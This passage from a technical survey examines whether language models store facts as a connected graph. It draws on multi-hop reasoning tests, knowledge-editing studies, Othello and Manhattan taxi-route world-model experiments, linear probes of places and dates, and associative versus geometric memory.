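The figures for Claude and Gemini come from prompts that end by counting from 1 to 300. These extra tokens carry no information about the question but give the model more computation, and they raised Gemini's two-hop score from 46% to 60%. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning directly, so counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but some of the remaining answers may have used hidden reasoning. More recently, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* put the limit of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at roughly four or five hops, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its author suspects that running layers repeatedly helps greatly with this kind of reasoning, which would fit Zhang and colleagues' result.

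Language models can have trouble joining facts even when they don't have to recall them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which the prompt stated three people's birth years and said who else was born in the same year as each. Asked for the birth year of one of those others, most models with up to eight billion weights scored near the 33.3% expected from guessing, and the best reached about 50%. Because the prompt supplied all the facts, the models' trouble was with taking the second step rather than with retrieving facts from their weights.

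### The route from Dallas to Austin

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) gives the clearest view of a path inside a large model. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They broke the model's activity down into features, patterns that each respond to a recognisable topic, and estimated how strongly each active feature influenced the others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer, "Austin". The model also used a weaker, direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside this two-step path.

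The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model's answer depended on the bridge, and that the second step applied to whichever state served as the bridge.

The resulting diagram, which Anthropic calls an attribution graph, differs from a knowledge graph despite looking like one. Its nodes are features active at particular tokens and layers, so Texas can appear several times, and some nodes stand for something like "say a capital" instead of an entity. Each edge is labeled with the strength of an influence instead of a relation, and the relation "capital" is a group of nodes. The direct edge from Dallas to Austin does not correspond to any fact in the question. A different prompt about Texas would produce a different graph.

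An attribution graph therefore records one computation, and inferring how the model's stored facts connect would require many. If the same Texas features led to Austin, to the Rio Grande and to the state's governor in hundreds of prompts, and replacing those features changed all those answers to match, the case for a stored node with several edges would be much stronger. The researchers also choose which features to group together and what to call them, so the diagram is partly their interpretation.

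### Changing an edge

Another way to find links between facts is to change one and see what else changes. Hase and colleagues (2021) used this idea to draw belief graphs in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*. Each node was a statement that a model classified as true or false. The researchers adjusted the model's weights to reverse one classification, then drew an arrow from that statement to every other statement whose classification also changed. An arrow means influence, which may be a proper consequence of the edit or accidental damage. If changing the model's classification of a statement about Pierre Curie's birthplace also changed its classification of one about the capital of Peru, the belief graph would link the two, though no sensible knowledge graph would. The small models of the time updated related statements only to a limited extent.

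In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing one fact in a model also changes the facts that should change with it. If an edit gives someone a new parent, for example, it may also give that person new siblings. On RippleEdits, a test of about 5,000 edits, the methods then available often changed the target fact without changing what followed from it. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than editing the weights.

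The problem persists in newer models. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, edited three models with seven or eight billion weights, including Qwen3-8B, and tested them on two-hop questions. For example, a model taught that an invented woman, Lena Hart, is now a citizen of Japan might be asked who her country's head of state is. The edited models could state their new facts 97% to 100% of the time, and before editing they knew 86% to 91% of the second facts, such as who Japan's head of state is. Yet after ordinary fine-tuning they answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions, compared with 51% to 54% with their original facts.

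Many tests hide this failure because they also include paths that end with the edited fact. For those paths, the correct answer is the word that fine-tuning taught the model to say, and Qwen2.5-7B got 81% to 89% of them right. In Shi's sample of 300 two-hop cases for that model, 241 ended with the edited fact.

Shi found that the second fact was intact but the edited first fact did not lead to it, and traced the failure to the model's representation of the phrase "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart". The model uses this representation for the second hop from the middle layers onward. At the last layer where it does so, the representation should resemble the model's ordinary representation of Japan. After fine-tuning, the phrase's representation was closer to that of the new entity than to that of the old one in only 38% of the questions, up from 23% before the edit. When Shi replaced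 it with the ordinary representation of the new entity, Qwen2.5's accuracy on a fill-in version of the questions rose from at most 28% to about 54%.

Training the phrase to resemble the right entity raised accuracy on the two-hop questions to between 62% and 71%, higher than for the models' original facts. However, the method trains the model on descriptions much like those in the questions. It shows how to connect an edited fact to later steps, but not whether other consequences, such as inverses, would follow.

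Edits also change facts they should not. In a graph, changing one person's citizenship to Japanese would leave everyone else's unchanged. But after fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 still answered correctly for only 42% of the facts it had known about other subjects of the same relation. With Shi's method, it did so for 66%.

All these experiments force a new fact into a finished model, often by repeating a few sentences dozens of times. Facts learned in ordinary training come with many related sentences, and the models' higher scores on their original facts suggest that these sentences help. A failed edit is therefore better evidence about the editing method than about how well the rest of the model's facts connect.

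### Other wordings and languages

A graph should give the same answer however someone phrases the question. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues found that BERT and similar models often changed their answers when the wording changed. Calderon and colleagues made 104 comparisons across 13 models between questions close to the text of Wikipedia and more natural versions, and found no significant effect of wording. This is a clear improvement, but the comparisons concern the distribution of scores, so a model could score equally well on both versions while getting somewhat different facts right in each.

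The evidence across languages is more mixed. Beckmann and Queloz describe how the Golden Gate Bridge pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used many of the same features to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, before other features selected the language of the answer. But in the Babylon extractions, the entities a model listed matched far less often across languages than between repeated runs in English. A model may share a node across languages without sharing all its edges, so that it recognises the same city in Italian and English but recalls different facts about it.

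### No common graph, or a graph that is hard to search

These failures may mean that the model has no common graph, only separate associations that happen to agree when the training text covered each of them. Or the model may store a graph but often fail to reach the right part of it from a given question.

Several results suggest that models store facts they fail to access. Hernandez and colleagues misled GPT-J with prompts that repeated a false statement, such as that England's capital is Oslo. The model then gave the correct answer only 2% of the time, but applying the relation's linear map to the model's representation of the subject gave the correct answer 54% of the time. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, the strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third without reasoning. Shi's replacement experiment also found that models had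 usable knowledge when they answered wrongly.

But none of these results requires a graph, since an encyclopedia with a poor index also contains facts that readers can't find. The stronger evidence against a common graph comes from cases where models showed no sign of the missing link. After fine-tuning in one direction, models tested in the other gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Zhang and colleagues' model couldn't use a fact as a second hop even though it had learned that fact perfectly. If the link had merely been hard to reach, we would expect at least a slight preference for the correct answer.

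However, those cases come from fine-tuning and from small models, so they can't establish what happens in a model such as GPT-6 Astra. The Dallas experiment shows that a large model can have a bridge that works like a shared node. The most plausible account on present evidence lies between the two readings, since models seem to share many nodes across questions, but the links are often one-way, sometimes duplicated, and usable only from certain starting points.

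Written reasoning compensates for much of this. Once a model has written "Lena Hart is a citizen of Japan", the second question is an ordinary one about Japan, which the model can start answering at its first layer. For a reverse question, it can think of likely candidates and check each in the forward direction. Reasoning also seems to help with single facts. In models designed to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues counted as stored but that the models could not recall directly, compared with at most about 20% of facts that did not count as stored. Even with reasoning, the strongest models could not recall 11% to 12% of the facts.

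A model that reasons in writing can therefore give coherent answers from facts that its weights do not connect, because the written steps connect them. Similarly, a person whose index lists books only by author can find who wrote a book by checking one author after another.

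## Whether models recover known maps and games

Nobody has a complete and correct graph of the facts in a language model's training text. When a model seems to get a fact wrong, the error may be in the model, the question or the reference used to check the answer. Board games and street maps avoid this problem because researchers know every node and edge of the true graph. They usually generate the training data from that graph too, so they can check a measured graph edge by edge. The drawback is that most of these experiments use small transformers trained only on moves or turns.

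A model can produce routes that fit no possible map even though a probe can easily read its position.

### Two histories and one state

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model exactly recovers a finite automaton, such as a street map, if and only if it always allows every valid next token and no invalid ones. But a model's next token can be valid nearly all the time even if the model has not recovered nearly all of the automaton, so the rate of valid next tokens is an unreliable measure of recovery.

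Their example is the disc-dropping game described earlier, which they call cumulative Connect-4. A program that always gives all seven columns equal probabilities can be wrong only when a column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, it has 1,001 possible heights, so no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%, of all positions.

Two boards might differ only in their first two columns. Board A has 10 discs in column 1 and 11 in column 2, while board B has 11 and 10. The shortest sequence of moves that is legal on A but not on B is 990 consecutive discs in column 1, because the last one doesn't fit on B. A test of only the next move therefore can't show whether a model distinguishes the two boards.

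The Myhill-Nerode theorem guarantees that, for any two states of an automaton with no redundant states, some sequence is legal from one but not the other. Vafa and colleagues define the Myhill-Nerode boundary between states q₁ and q₂ as the set of all sequences that are legal from q₁ but not from q₂, and that stop at the first move where the two differ. Similarly, a model's boundary between two histories s₁ and s₂ is the set of sequences that the model would generate after s₁ but not after s₂, again stopping at the first difference. A sequence counts as one the model would generate if the model assigns every token in it a probability above a threshold, which is 1% in the main experiments.

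The compression test uses two histories that reach the same state, such as two routes to the same corner. Anything legal after one is legal after the other, so the true boundary is empty, and the model passes if its own boundary is empty as well. The distinction test uses histories that reach different states and produces two scores:

recall = share of the true boundary that the model allows after s₁ but not after s₂

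precision = share of the model's boundary that is legal from q₁ but not from q₂

The Connect-4 program passes every compression test because it treats all histories alike. For the same reason, its distinction recall is zero.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each street labelled with one of eight compass directions. The city's taxi records list only where each ride began and ended, so the researchers generated the routes themselves. Each training sequence contains an origin, a destination, the turns between them and an end marker. One training set used the shortest routes. Another used the routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly changed street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third used random walks.

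| Training routes | Training tokens | Next turn legal | Location read by probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 120 million | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 1.7 billion | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first column of results is rounded, and no model was perfect. The model trained on shortest routes also found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. But it treated two routes to the same place as equivalent only 10% of the time, even though its directions and a linear probe for the current intersection each suggest that it learned the city's map well.

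The compression test is strict. The researchers sample 30 complete routes after one history, and the model fails if any turn in them falls below the threshold after the other history. If each route had 50 turns, the model would have 1,500 chances to fail, and a model that disagreed about one turn in 2,000 would fail about half the tests. When the researchers looked only one turn ahead, the random-walk model scored 100% instead of 50%.

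The distinction test is also somewhat unfair to the models trained on shortest routes. The automaton allows every legal route to the destination, however roundabout, but training on shortest routes should make the probability of roundabout ones almost zero. The models' low recall may partly reflect this training rather than a failure to learn the streets. The test is fairest to the random-walk model, which almost always distinguishes different places but often fails to treat different routes to the same place alike.

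Detours provide a more practical test. At each turn, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn that still left a way to reach the destination. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 8%. The training routes average about 40 tokens, so at 1% roughly two thirds of trips would have had no detour. The model therefore seems to have rarely produced a valid route after even one detour. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time with a 50% chance of a detour at each turn, and 74% of the time with a 75% chance.

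Random walks go down streets that no efficient route would use, so they contain examples of what can follow a pointless turn. But the random-walk model was also trained on about 39 times as many tokens as the shortest-route model, and had 1.5 billion weights instead of 89 million. The traffic model was as large as the random-walk model and had 14 times as much data as the shortest-route model, yet it did slightly worse than the shortest-route model on compression and detours. Variety in the routes therefore probably matters more than model size or the amount of data.

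### How the reconstructed map is drawn

To draw the map implied by a model's directions, Vafa and colleagues collected its routes for 6,400 random pairs of intersections. These trips are unlike the taxi rides, and between 20% and 35% of the routes were invalid. An algorithm then built the map:

1. Put all the real intersections in their true positions, with no streets.
2. Follow a route turn by turn. If the new map already has a street in the required direction, use it. If it doesn't but Manhattan does, add the real street.
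3. If Manhattan has no such street, invent one to a nearby intersection, choosing the intersection that lets the route continue for longest.
4. Give up on the route if the intersection already has the maximum number of streets.

The researchers allowed between four and eight streets per intersection and limited each street's length to half a mile or a mile. Every version of the map contained impossible streets, such as one labelled northwest that leaves an intersection facing east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others.

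This procedure favors the model, since it supplies the intersections and uses real streets wherever they fit. But the invented streets come partly from the algorithm. The model produces only a wrong turn, and the algorithm's rule determines where the street leads, so a different rule could draw a different street. The algorithm also assumes that all the routes come from a single map, which may be false. A flyover on the map is good evidence that some of the model's routes don't fit Manhattan, but weak evidence that the model represents a street there.

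The researchers also tested whether a model with a correct map and a few slips would produce the same picture. They took valid routes, changed the label of one random turn in as many of them as the model had got wrong, and ran the algorithm again. The result looked much more like Manhattan, so the model's errors are not just random slips. However, the best-known picture of the model's map, full of flyovers, comes from the random-walk version that coped so well with detours, so how bad a reconstructed map looks is a poor guide to how often the model will fail.

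### Reading and editing an Othello board

The best positive evidence comes from Othello, a game played on an eight-by-eight board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. A player places a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a line between it and another of the player's own, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves such as "F5, D6", without ever showing it a board or the rules.

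After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any of the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. When tested on games with all four openings, this copy had an error rate of only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misread more than 20% of squares. A nonlinear probe misread only 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% when applied to a network with random weights. But a nonlinear probe might do part of the computation itself.

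*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) removed most of that doubt by changing the labels. When the labels were whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, a linear probe was right for 99.6% of squares at the best layer. With black and white as labels, linear probes reached only about 75%. Converting "mine" to "black" requires reversing the answer on every second move, which a linear probe can't do because it only computes a weighted sum. Researchers who had tried only linear probes for colour would have concluded that the network had no simple representation of the board.

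Othello also avoids a problem with tic-tac-toe, where adding up each player's moves gives the board directly. An Othello disc can change colour many times after a player places it, so no weighted sum of the moves gives its colour. The board can therefore count as learned under the definition Li, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed.

The network also uses the board it encodes. Li and colleagues altered its internal state until the probe's reading changed for the colour of one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The alteration reduced the average number of errors, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones, from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce, which could not have appeared in training. Nanda and colleagues achieved the same effect simply by adding a vector for "mine" or "yours",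 which reduced the average from 2.72 errors to 0.10.

The network trained on random games also passes the tests that the taxi models failed. Vafa and colleagues measured scores of 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for recall. A copy trained on human championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27, even though about 95% of its top predictions were legal. When random legal moves replaced 10% of each network's choices, the network trained on random games still produced valid games 97% of the time, compared with only 5% for the championship network. As in Manhattan, the training sets differed in size as well as variety, and the championship set had only about 110,000 games. Expert players also avoid many legal moves, so a network that imitates them may score badly on these tests for that reason alone.

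*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) repeated the probing and classified 99.4% of squares correctly. It then deleted the directions that each square's probe used and trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell to 33%, no better than guessing among three labels, so the network does not seem to keep a second copy of the board that a linear probe could read. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the question to several other language models. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) tried to separate squares from colours, whereas independent probes treat each combination of the two as an unrelated label.

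A probe that reads the contents of every square does not show that the network represents which squares are next to each other. Li and colleagues plotted the vectors that their probes used for each square and found an arrangement somewhat like the board's grid. But a random network also gave a jumbled version of the grid, and they did not quantify the difference. The evidence that the network encodes the board's contents is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it encodes the grid as a graph.

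### A collection of local rules

An Othello game can last 60 moves, so the eight-layer network can't update the board after every move as a person would. Nanda and colleagues traced part of what it does instead. Attention heads in the first layer copy information about which squares players have used, which is enough to tell empty squares from occupied ones 98.9% of the time. Some heads draw only on the moves of the player whose turn it is, and others only on the opponent's. Linear probes can also read which discs have just changed colour.

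The rest of the computation may be a collection of narrow rules. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found "bags of heuristics" in networks trained on Othello and arithmetic. In Othello, these are independent rules that each cover a small part of the board. For example, one rule might be that D4 changes colour if a player has just moved to D3, the opponent has D4 and the player has D5. Those researchers could not rule out a single compact algorithm alongside the rules, but thought it more likely that there were only the rules.

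The network also has shortcuts that don't need the whole board. Nanda and colleagues looked for the first layer at which a probe could read all 64 squares correctly, and the first at which the network's predicted moves were all correct. From about the thirtieth move onwards, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in a game, most of the few empty squares are legal moves, so a rough rule is often enough. Even then, editing the network's internal board changed its predictions as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors. The network seems to use the board and the shortcuts at once, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku linked Dallas to Austin both directly and through Texas.

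Local rules are a reason to doubt that the network has learned Othello as a rulebook states it, but only a weak objection to the claim that it represents the board, because enough correct rules will produce the correct board. Othello's own rules are also local, since whether a disc changes colour depends only on the lines through the square just played. A collection of local rules can fail in positions that none of them covers, but the compression score of 0.98 suggests that such positions are rare in random games for the network trained on those games.

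### What a model learns next

In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues test whether a network has learned a world model by training it on many new artificial tasks. For each task, they train the network on 100 examples in which the answer depends only on the state, then look at its answers for other inputs. If the network has learned the true states, two histories that lead to the same state should get the same answer on every task. Histories that lead to different states should not consistently get the same answer across tasks. The researchers call this test an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to find certain kinds of patterns when the data leave several possibilities open.

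For Othello, each task randomly assigned 0 or 1 to every board. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. The Othello-trained transformer confused boards more often if they allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to output the whole board, many of the output boards were wrong but still had the right set of legal moves. They conclude that the networks often recover only "enough of" the board to work out which moves are legal.

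This is less damaging than it sounds. Nanda and colleagues' probe got 99.6% of squares right, but if its errors were independent, it would get all 64 right in only about 77% of positions. The random labels are also a strange test, because a network that represents the board square by square would naturally give similar answers for boards that differ by one disc, and would score lower as a result.

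The same study reported better results on meaningful tasks. A transformer trained first on Othello judged whether black or white had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% without that training. This gain would be hard to explain if the network had learned nothing about the board that it could reuse.

### Orbits without gravity

In the study's best-known test, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, written as sequences of coordinates. It predicted the planets' future positions with an R² above 0.9999. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by describing them as ellipses, but only Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained them and applied to other problems. Under that law, the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

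The researchers trained the network further to predict this force, but its predictions were poor. They then used a program to search for a formula that fit the predictions. On five random samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers applied the same procedure to a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

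In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace much of the failure to how the coordinates were turned into tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token, so at the start of training, neighbouring intervals were no more related than any other two. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, the best linear map from the token vectors to the true coordinates reached an R² of only 0.86, and points on a circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud. The network could hardly learn a law that depends on distances when it couldn't reliably work them out.

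Liu and colleagues therefore gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. The networks' internal representations then depended on how many past positions they could use. With only the last two, linear probes recovered the gravitational force with an R² of about 0.999. With 100, the R² for force was about 0.9, but probes for the size and shape of the ellipse reached 0.998. The networks with longer histories also predicted the orbits more accurately. They had learned something closer to Kepler's model than to Newton's, so a network that fails the test for one world model may still have another.

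The Newtonian result is weaker evidence than the 0.999 suggests. Over a short interval, each component of the force is almost exactly proportional to xₜ₊₁ − 2xₜ + xₜ₋₁, where the x's are three successive values of that coordinate. Any network that accurately predicts the next position from the previous two must therefore compute something very close to the force. A force so easily calculated from the input and output together is hardly an emergent world model in the sense used earlier.

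### Linear maps of places and dates

Large language models learn about the world from ordinary text, not lists of moves. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama 2 models tens of thousands of news headlines and names of places, historical figures and works of art. They then trained linear probes to predict coordinates or dates from the models' representation of the last token in each name or headline.

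| What the probe predicted | R² for Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide | 0.91 |
| Coordinates of places in the United States | 0.86 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 0.36 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 0.84 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.89 |
| Date of news headlines | 0.75 |

More complicated probes did hardly any better. But a probe could succeed even if the model had no map, by learning where each country is and putting every place in the middle of its country. So Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training. For each place, they measured the error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to its true location than it put the place itself. Random guessing would give an error of 0.5. The error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 for the missing countries. The probe tended to get their direction right but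 not their exact position. When Gurnee and Tegmark left out a borough of New York, the error was 0.43, so the model's map of the city did little to help the probe locate parts it had not been trained on.

There is also some evidence that Llama 2 7B uses its representation of dates. Gurnee and Tegmark found a single neuron in the model that tracked when works appeared. Fixing it at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, film or book. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) extends the search to curved arrangements in the same model, using release dates and American places from Gurnee and Tegmark's data.

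A map of this kind can arise just from which words occur together. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2009 study by Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan showing that language encodes geographical information in this way. Louwerse and Nick Benesh later found the layout of Middle-earth in the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. Gurnee and Tegmark say that such studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. But Barenholtz's later comparison used thousands of places, and static word vectors still contained much, though not all, of the geography.

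Coordinates also differ from a graph. Oslo's and Rome's coordinates are enough to show that Oslo is north of Rome, and "north of" relations derived from coordinates never contradict each other. But coordinates don't show which cities are joined by a direct railway line or which country governs an island. A model with an excellent linear map could still need to store those edges separately.

### A readable position on an incoherent map

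A location probe tests whether a model tracks its current position on the map. The compression test concerns which streets lead away from that position, both immediately and later in the route. Tracking the position correctly does not guarantee that the model gets those streets right.

Suppose two routes reach the same corner, and the network's internal states are (5, 1) after the first and (5, −1) after the second. The first number identifies the corner, and the second is left over from the route. A linear probe that reads only the first number identifies the corner correctly both times. But if the rest of the network allows a turn east only when the two numbers add up to more than 5, it will allow the turn after the first route and forbid it after the second. The network uses the location that the probe recovers, but the turns it allows also depend on the route taken.

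Two details of the taxi experiment fit this explanation. For the shortest-route model, compression was worse at intersections with more two-way streets, where the network has to treat more possible routes alike. The random-walk model's predictions never differed on the next turn in the one-step test, only on later turns, so even small traces of the route may affect later predictions. Neither detail proves that this is the mechanism. Researchers could test it directly by swapping the internal states from two routes to the same intersection and seeing whether the later turns change.

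General-purpose language models can show a similar split. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about who sits where in a row of three seats. It solved every puzzle that had only one possible answer. They then gave it pairs of different clue sets that allowed the same arrangements, and asked whether a further statement could be true. It treated the two sets alike in only 21% of cases.

The Othello network shows that a transformer can have both a readable state and consistent continuations. Its varied training data probably helped, but the game itself may have helped too. The same few rules apply all over the Othello board, so what a network learns about capturing discs in one corner resembles what it needs in another. No rule would let a model infer every one-way street and dead end in Manhattan from the others. Many of the map's 9,846 edges have to be learned one at a time, as do most facts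 in a knowledge graph. A model can't work out Marie Curie's birthplace from where other physicists were born, for example. For stored facts, the taxi models may therefore be a better guide than the Othello network.

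## How a graph learned in training is stored

A network that has to learn a graph one edge at a time can store it in at least two ways. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) calls them associative and geometric memory. In an associative memory, each node has an arbitrary vector, and the weights act as a lookup table of which vectors go together. In a geometric memory, the arrangement of the vectors records the links, so nodes a few steps apart in the graph also have vectors that are closer together than those of distant nodes. Both can reproduce every edge, but a geometric memory also contains relationships that appear in no training example.

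### Two ways to store a path

Suppose a network learns the path A-B-C-D from its three links. After reading a node u, it gives every node v a score for how likely v is to come next. In an associative memory, the score is

f(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

Each node u has a vector Φ(u), and the weight matrix W is the sum of Φ(u)Φ(v)ᵀ over all edges (u, v). The vectors are random or perpendicular, so by themselves they contain no information about the graph. In the simplest case, the vector for A is (1, 0, 0, 0), the vector for B is (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. W is then the graph's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for every linked pair of nodes and a 0 for every other pair.

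A geometric memory needs no W, because the score is the inner product of the two vectors:

f(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

The inner product of two of these vectors is the product of their first coordinates plus the product of their second coordinates. For the path, the vectors could be A = (0.47, 0.47), B = (0.77, 0.29), C = (0.77, −0.29) and D = (0.47, −0.47).

| Pair | Steps apart | Adjacency matrix | Its square | Inner product |
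|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A and C | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.22 |
| A and D | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Squaring the adjacency matrix counts the two-step routes between nodes, so the result has a 1 for A and C, which B connects. An associative memory contains this information only implicitly, so the network has to do a further calculation to get it. The inner products provide it immediately, since they are 0.50 for all neighbours, 0.22 for nodes two steps apart and 0 for the two ends.

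These vectors come from the adjacency matrix's eigenvectors. An eigenvector assigns a number to each node, and multiplying it by the matrix only scales those numbers by a constant, the eigenvalue. The path's eigenvalues are 1.62, 0.62, −0.62 and −1.62, and the vectors above use only the eigenvectors for the two positive ones. Squaring the matrix squares its eigenvalues, so with each further step the eigenvector for 1.62 grows relative to the one for 0.62. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues therefore contain most of the information about distant parts of a graph.

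Leaving out the other two patterns makes the memory approximate. The inner product of B with itself is 0.67, which is higher than its inner product with A or C, so a network that used only these inner products would predict that B follows B.

### Choosing an arm of a star

The main experiment uses a path-star graph, in which many arms of equal length extend from a central node, the root. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the task in 2024 to make next-token prediction fail. The model receives a leaf, the node at the end of one arm, and has to write the path from the root to it. Only the first step is hard, because the model must choose the right arm. After that, each node has just one onward neighbour. When the graph was in the prompt, transformers chose an arm at random, even with very few arms.

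Noroozizadeh and colleagues instead used one enormous graph and trained a 12-layer transformer to memorise it:

1. Edge examples consist of two adjacent nodes. They cover every edge in both directions.
2. Path examples give a leaf, followed by a few blank tokens that allow more computation, and ask for the path from the root. They cover 75% of the arms.
3. In the strictest version, training counts only the first step of each path, so the model gets no feedback on the later steps.
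4. The test uses the leaves of the remaining arms. The model has seen every edge of these arms separately, but never a path along them.

The model chose the right first step with up to 100% accuracy on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. A random guess would be right 0.01% of the time on a graph with 10,000 arms. Mamba, a sequence model without attention, also succeeded.

With only a lookup table, the network would have to find the leaf's inward neighbour, then that node's inward neighbour, and so on for up to ten steps. Getting all but one of these lookups right would usually produce an answer as wrong as getting none right, so training could not reward partial progress. The number of possible sequences of operations also grows exponentially with the path's length. Shorter practice paths, feedback on intermediate nodes or overlap between training and test paths could have helped, but the researchers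 excluded them.

Nobody has proved that this task is hard to learn with a lookup table, since such theoretical results usually concern the hardest function in a large class. As a preliminary check, Noroozizadeh and colleagues fixed the node vectors at random values and trained the rest of the transformer. It failed even after 50,000 passes through the data, but this may be partly because fixing the vectors leaves far fewer weights to adjust.

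If all the nodes on an arm have similar vectors, the task takes only one step, which is to find the root's neighbour whose vector is most like the leaf's. The trained vectors were arranged this way. Leaves were more similar to the first node of their own arm than to those of other arms, even for arms left out of the path examples.

The transformer did better than chance on a harder graph, in which the arms keep branching so that every step requires a choice. But it had much more trouble when the test paths shared no first step with the training paths.

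### Four rejected explanations

Both kinds of memory fit the training data, so something must favour geometry. Noroozizadeh and colleagues consider four candidates and reject them all.

Leaves and first nodes on the same arm still had similar vectors when the researchers trained the transformer on edges alone, without the paths that could have forced the vectors into a useful arrangement. When they then trained that transformer on first steps, it briefly reached high accuracy on unseen arms before getting worse. The edges alone seem to have been enough to produce much of the arrangement.

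The network also had room for a lookup table. According to earlier theoretical work, a layer with vectors of length 384 can store about 384² (147,000) links, and the graph with 50,000 nodes has only about 100,000, counting both directions. The researchers also trained small networks on four tiny graphs, including a four-by-four grid and a 15-node ring. These networks learned every edge as a lookup table when the node vectors were fixed, but developed a geometry when the vectors could change.

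Training can find a lookup table very quickly, but a lookup table may not be easier to find than a geometry under the conditions in which geometry forms. On the tiny graphs, a network with vectors of length 512 learned a lookup table in two steps of training, while a geometry took 100 to 200. However, the two steps used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 0.1, at which no geometry formed. The geometries formed at rates of 0.01 and 0.001. With vectors of length 32 and a rate of 0.01, the lookup table took about 500 steps on two of the graphs.

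The last candidate explanation is that training favors short descriptions. A straight line that separates two groups of points takes a few numbers to describe, however many points there are, while a list grows with every point. A geometry doesn't offer the same savings for the edges of a sparse graph. By the researchers' count, a lookup table for a ring of n nodes takes n log₂ n bits, and placing the nodes on a circle takes 2n log₂(n/2). For 15 nodes, that is about 59 bits for the table and 87 for the circle. Storing each link in both directions would bring the table to 117 bits, more than the circle, but geometries also formed in a small transformer that had seen only one direction.

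This argument applies to graphs with about as many edges as nodes. GPTKB 2.0, the graph that Hu and colleagues extracted from GPT-5.1, has 24 triples per entity. A geometry might well be the shorter description of a graph that dense.

The form of storage can also depend on technical settings that have nothing to do with the facts. When the weights started at the small values typical of GPT models, the ring's vectors formed a geometry even without a penalty on large weights. With much larger starting weights and a low learning rate, the network stored the same ring as a pure lookup table. Raising the learning rate or adding a strong penalty on large weights brought the geometry back.

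### Spectral bias

To find out where the geometry comes from, Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied a simpler network with no middle layer, which can't store an ordinary lookup table. It closely resembles Node2Vec, a method for turning the nodes of a graph into vectors. The network scores each pair of nodes by their inner product, and each training step changes the vectors by

ΔV = η C V

V is a matrix whose rows are the node vectors, and η is the learning rate. C depends on the difference between the true probabilities of each next node and the network's predicted probabilities.

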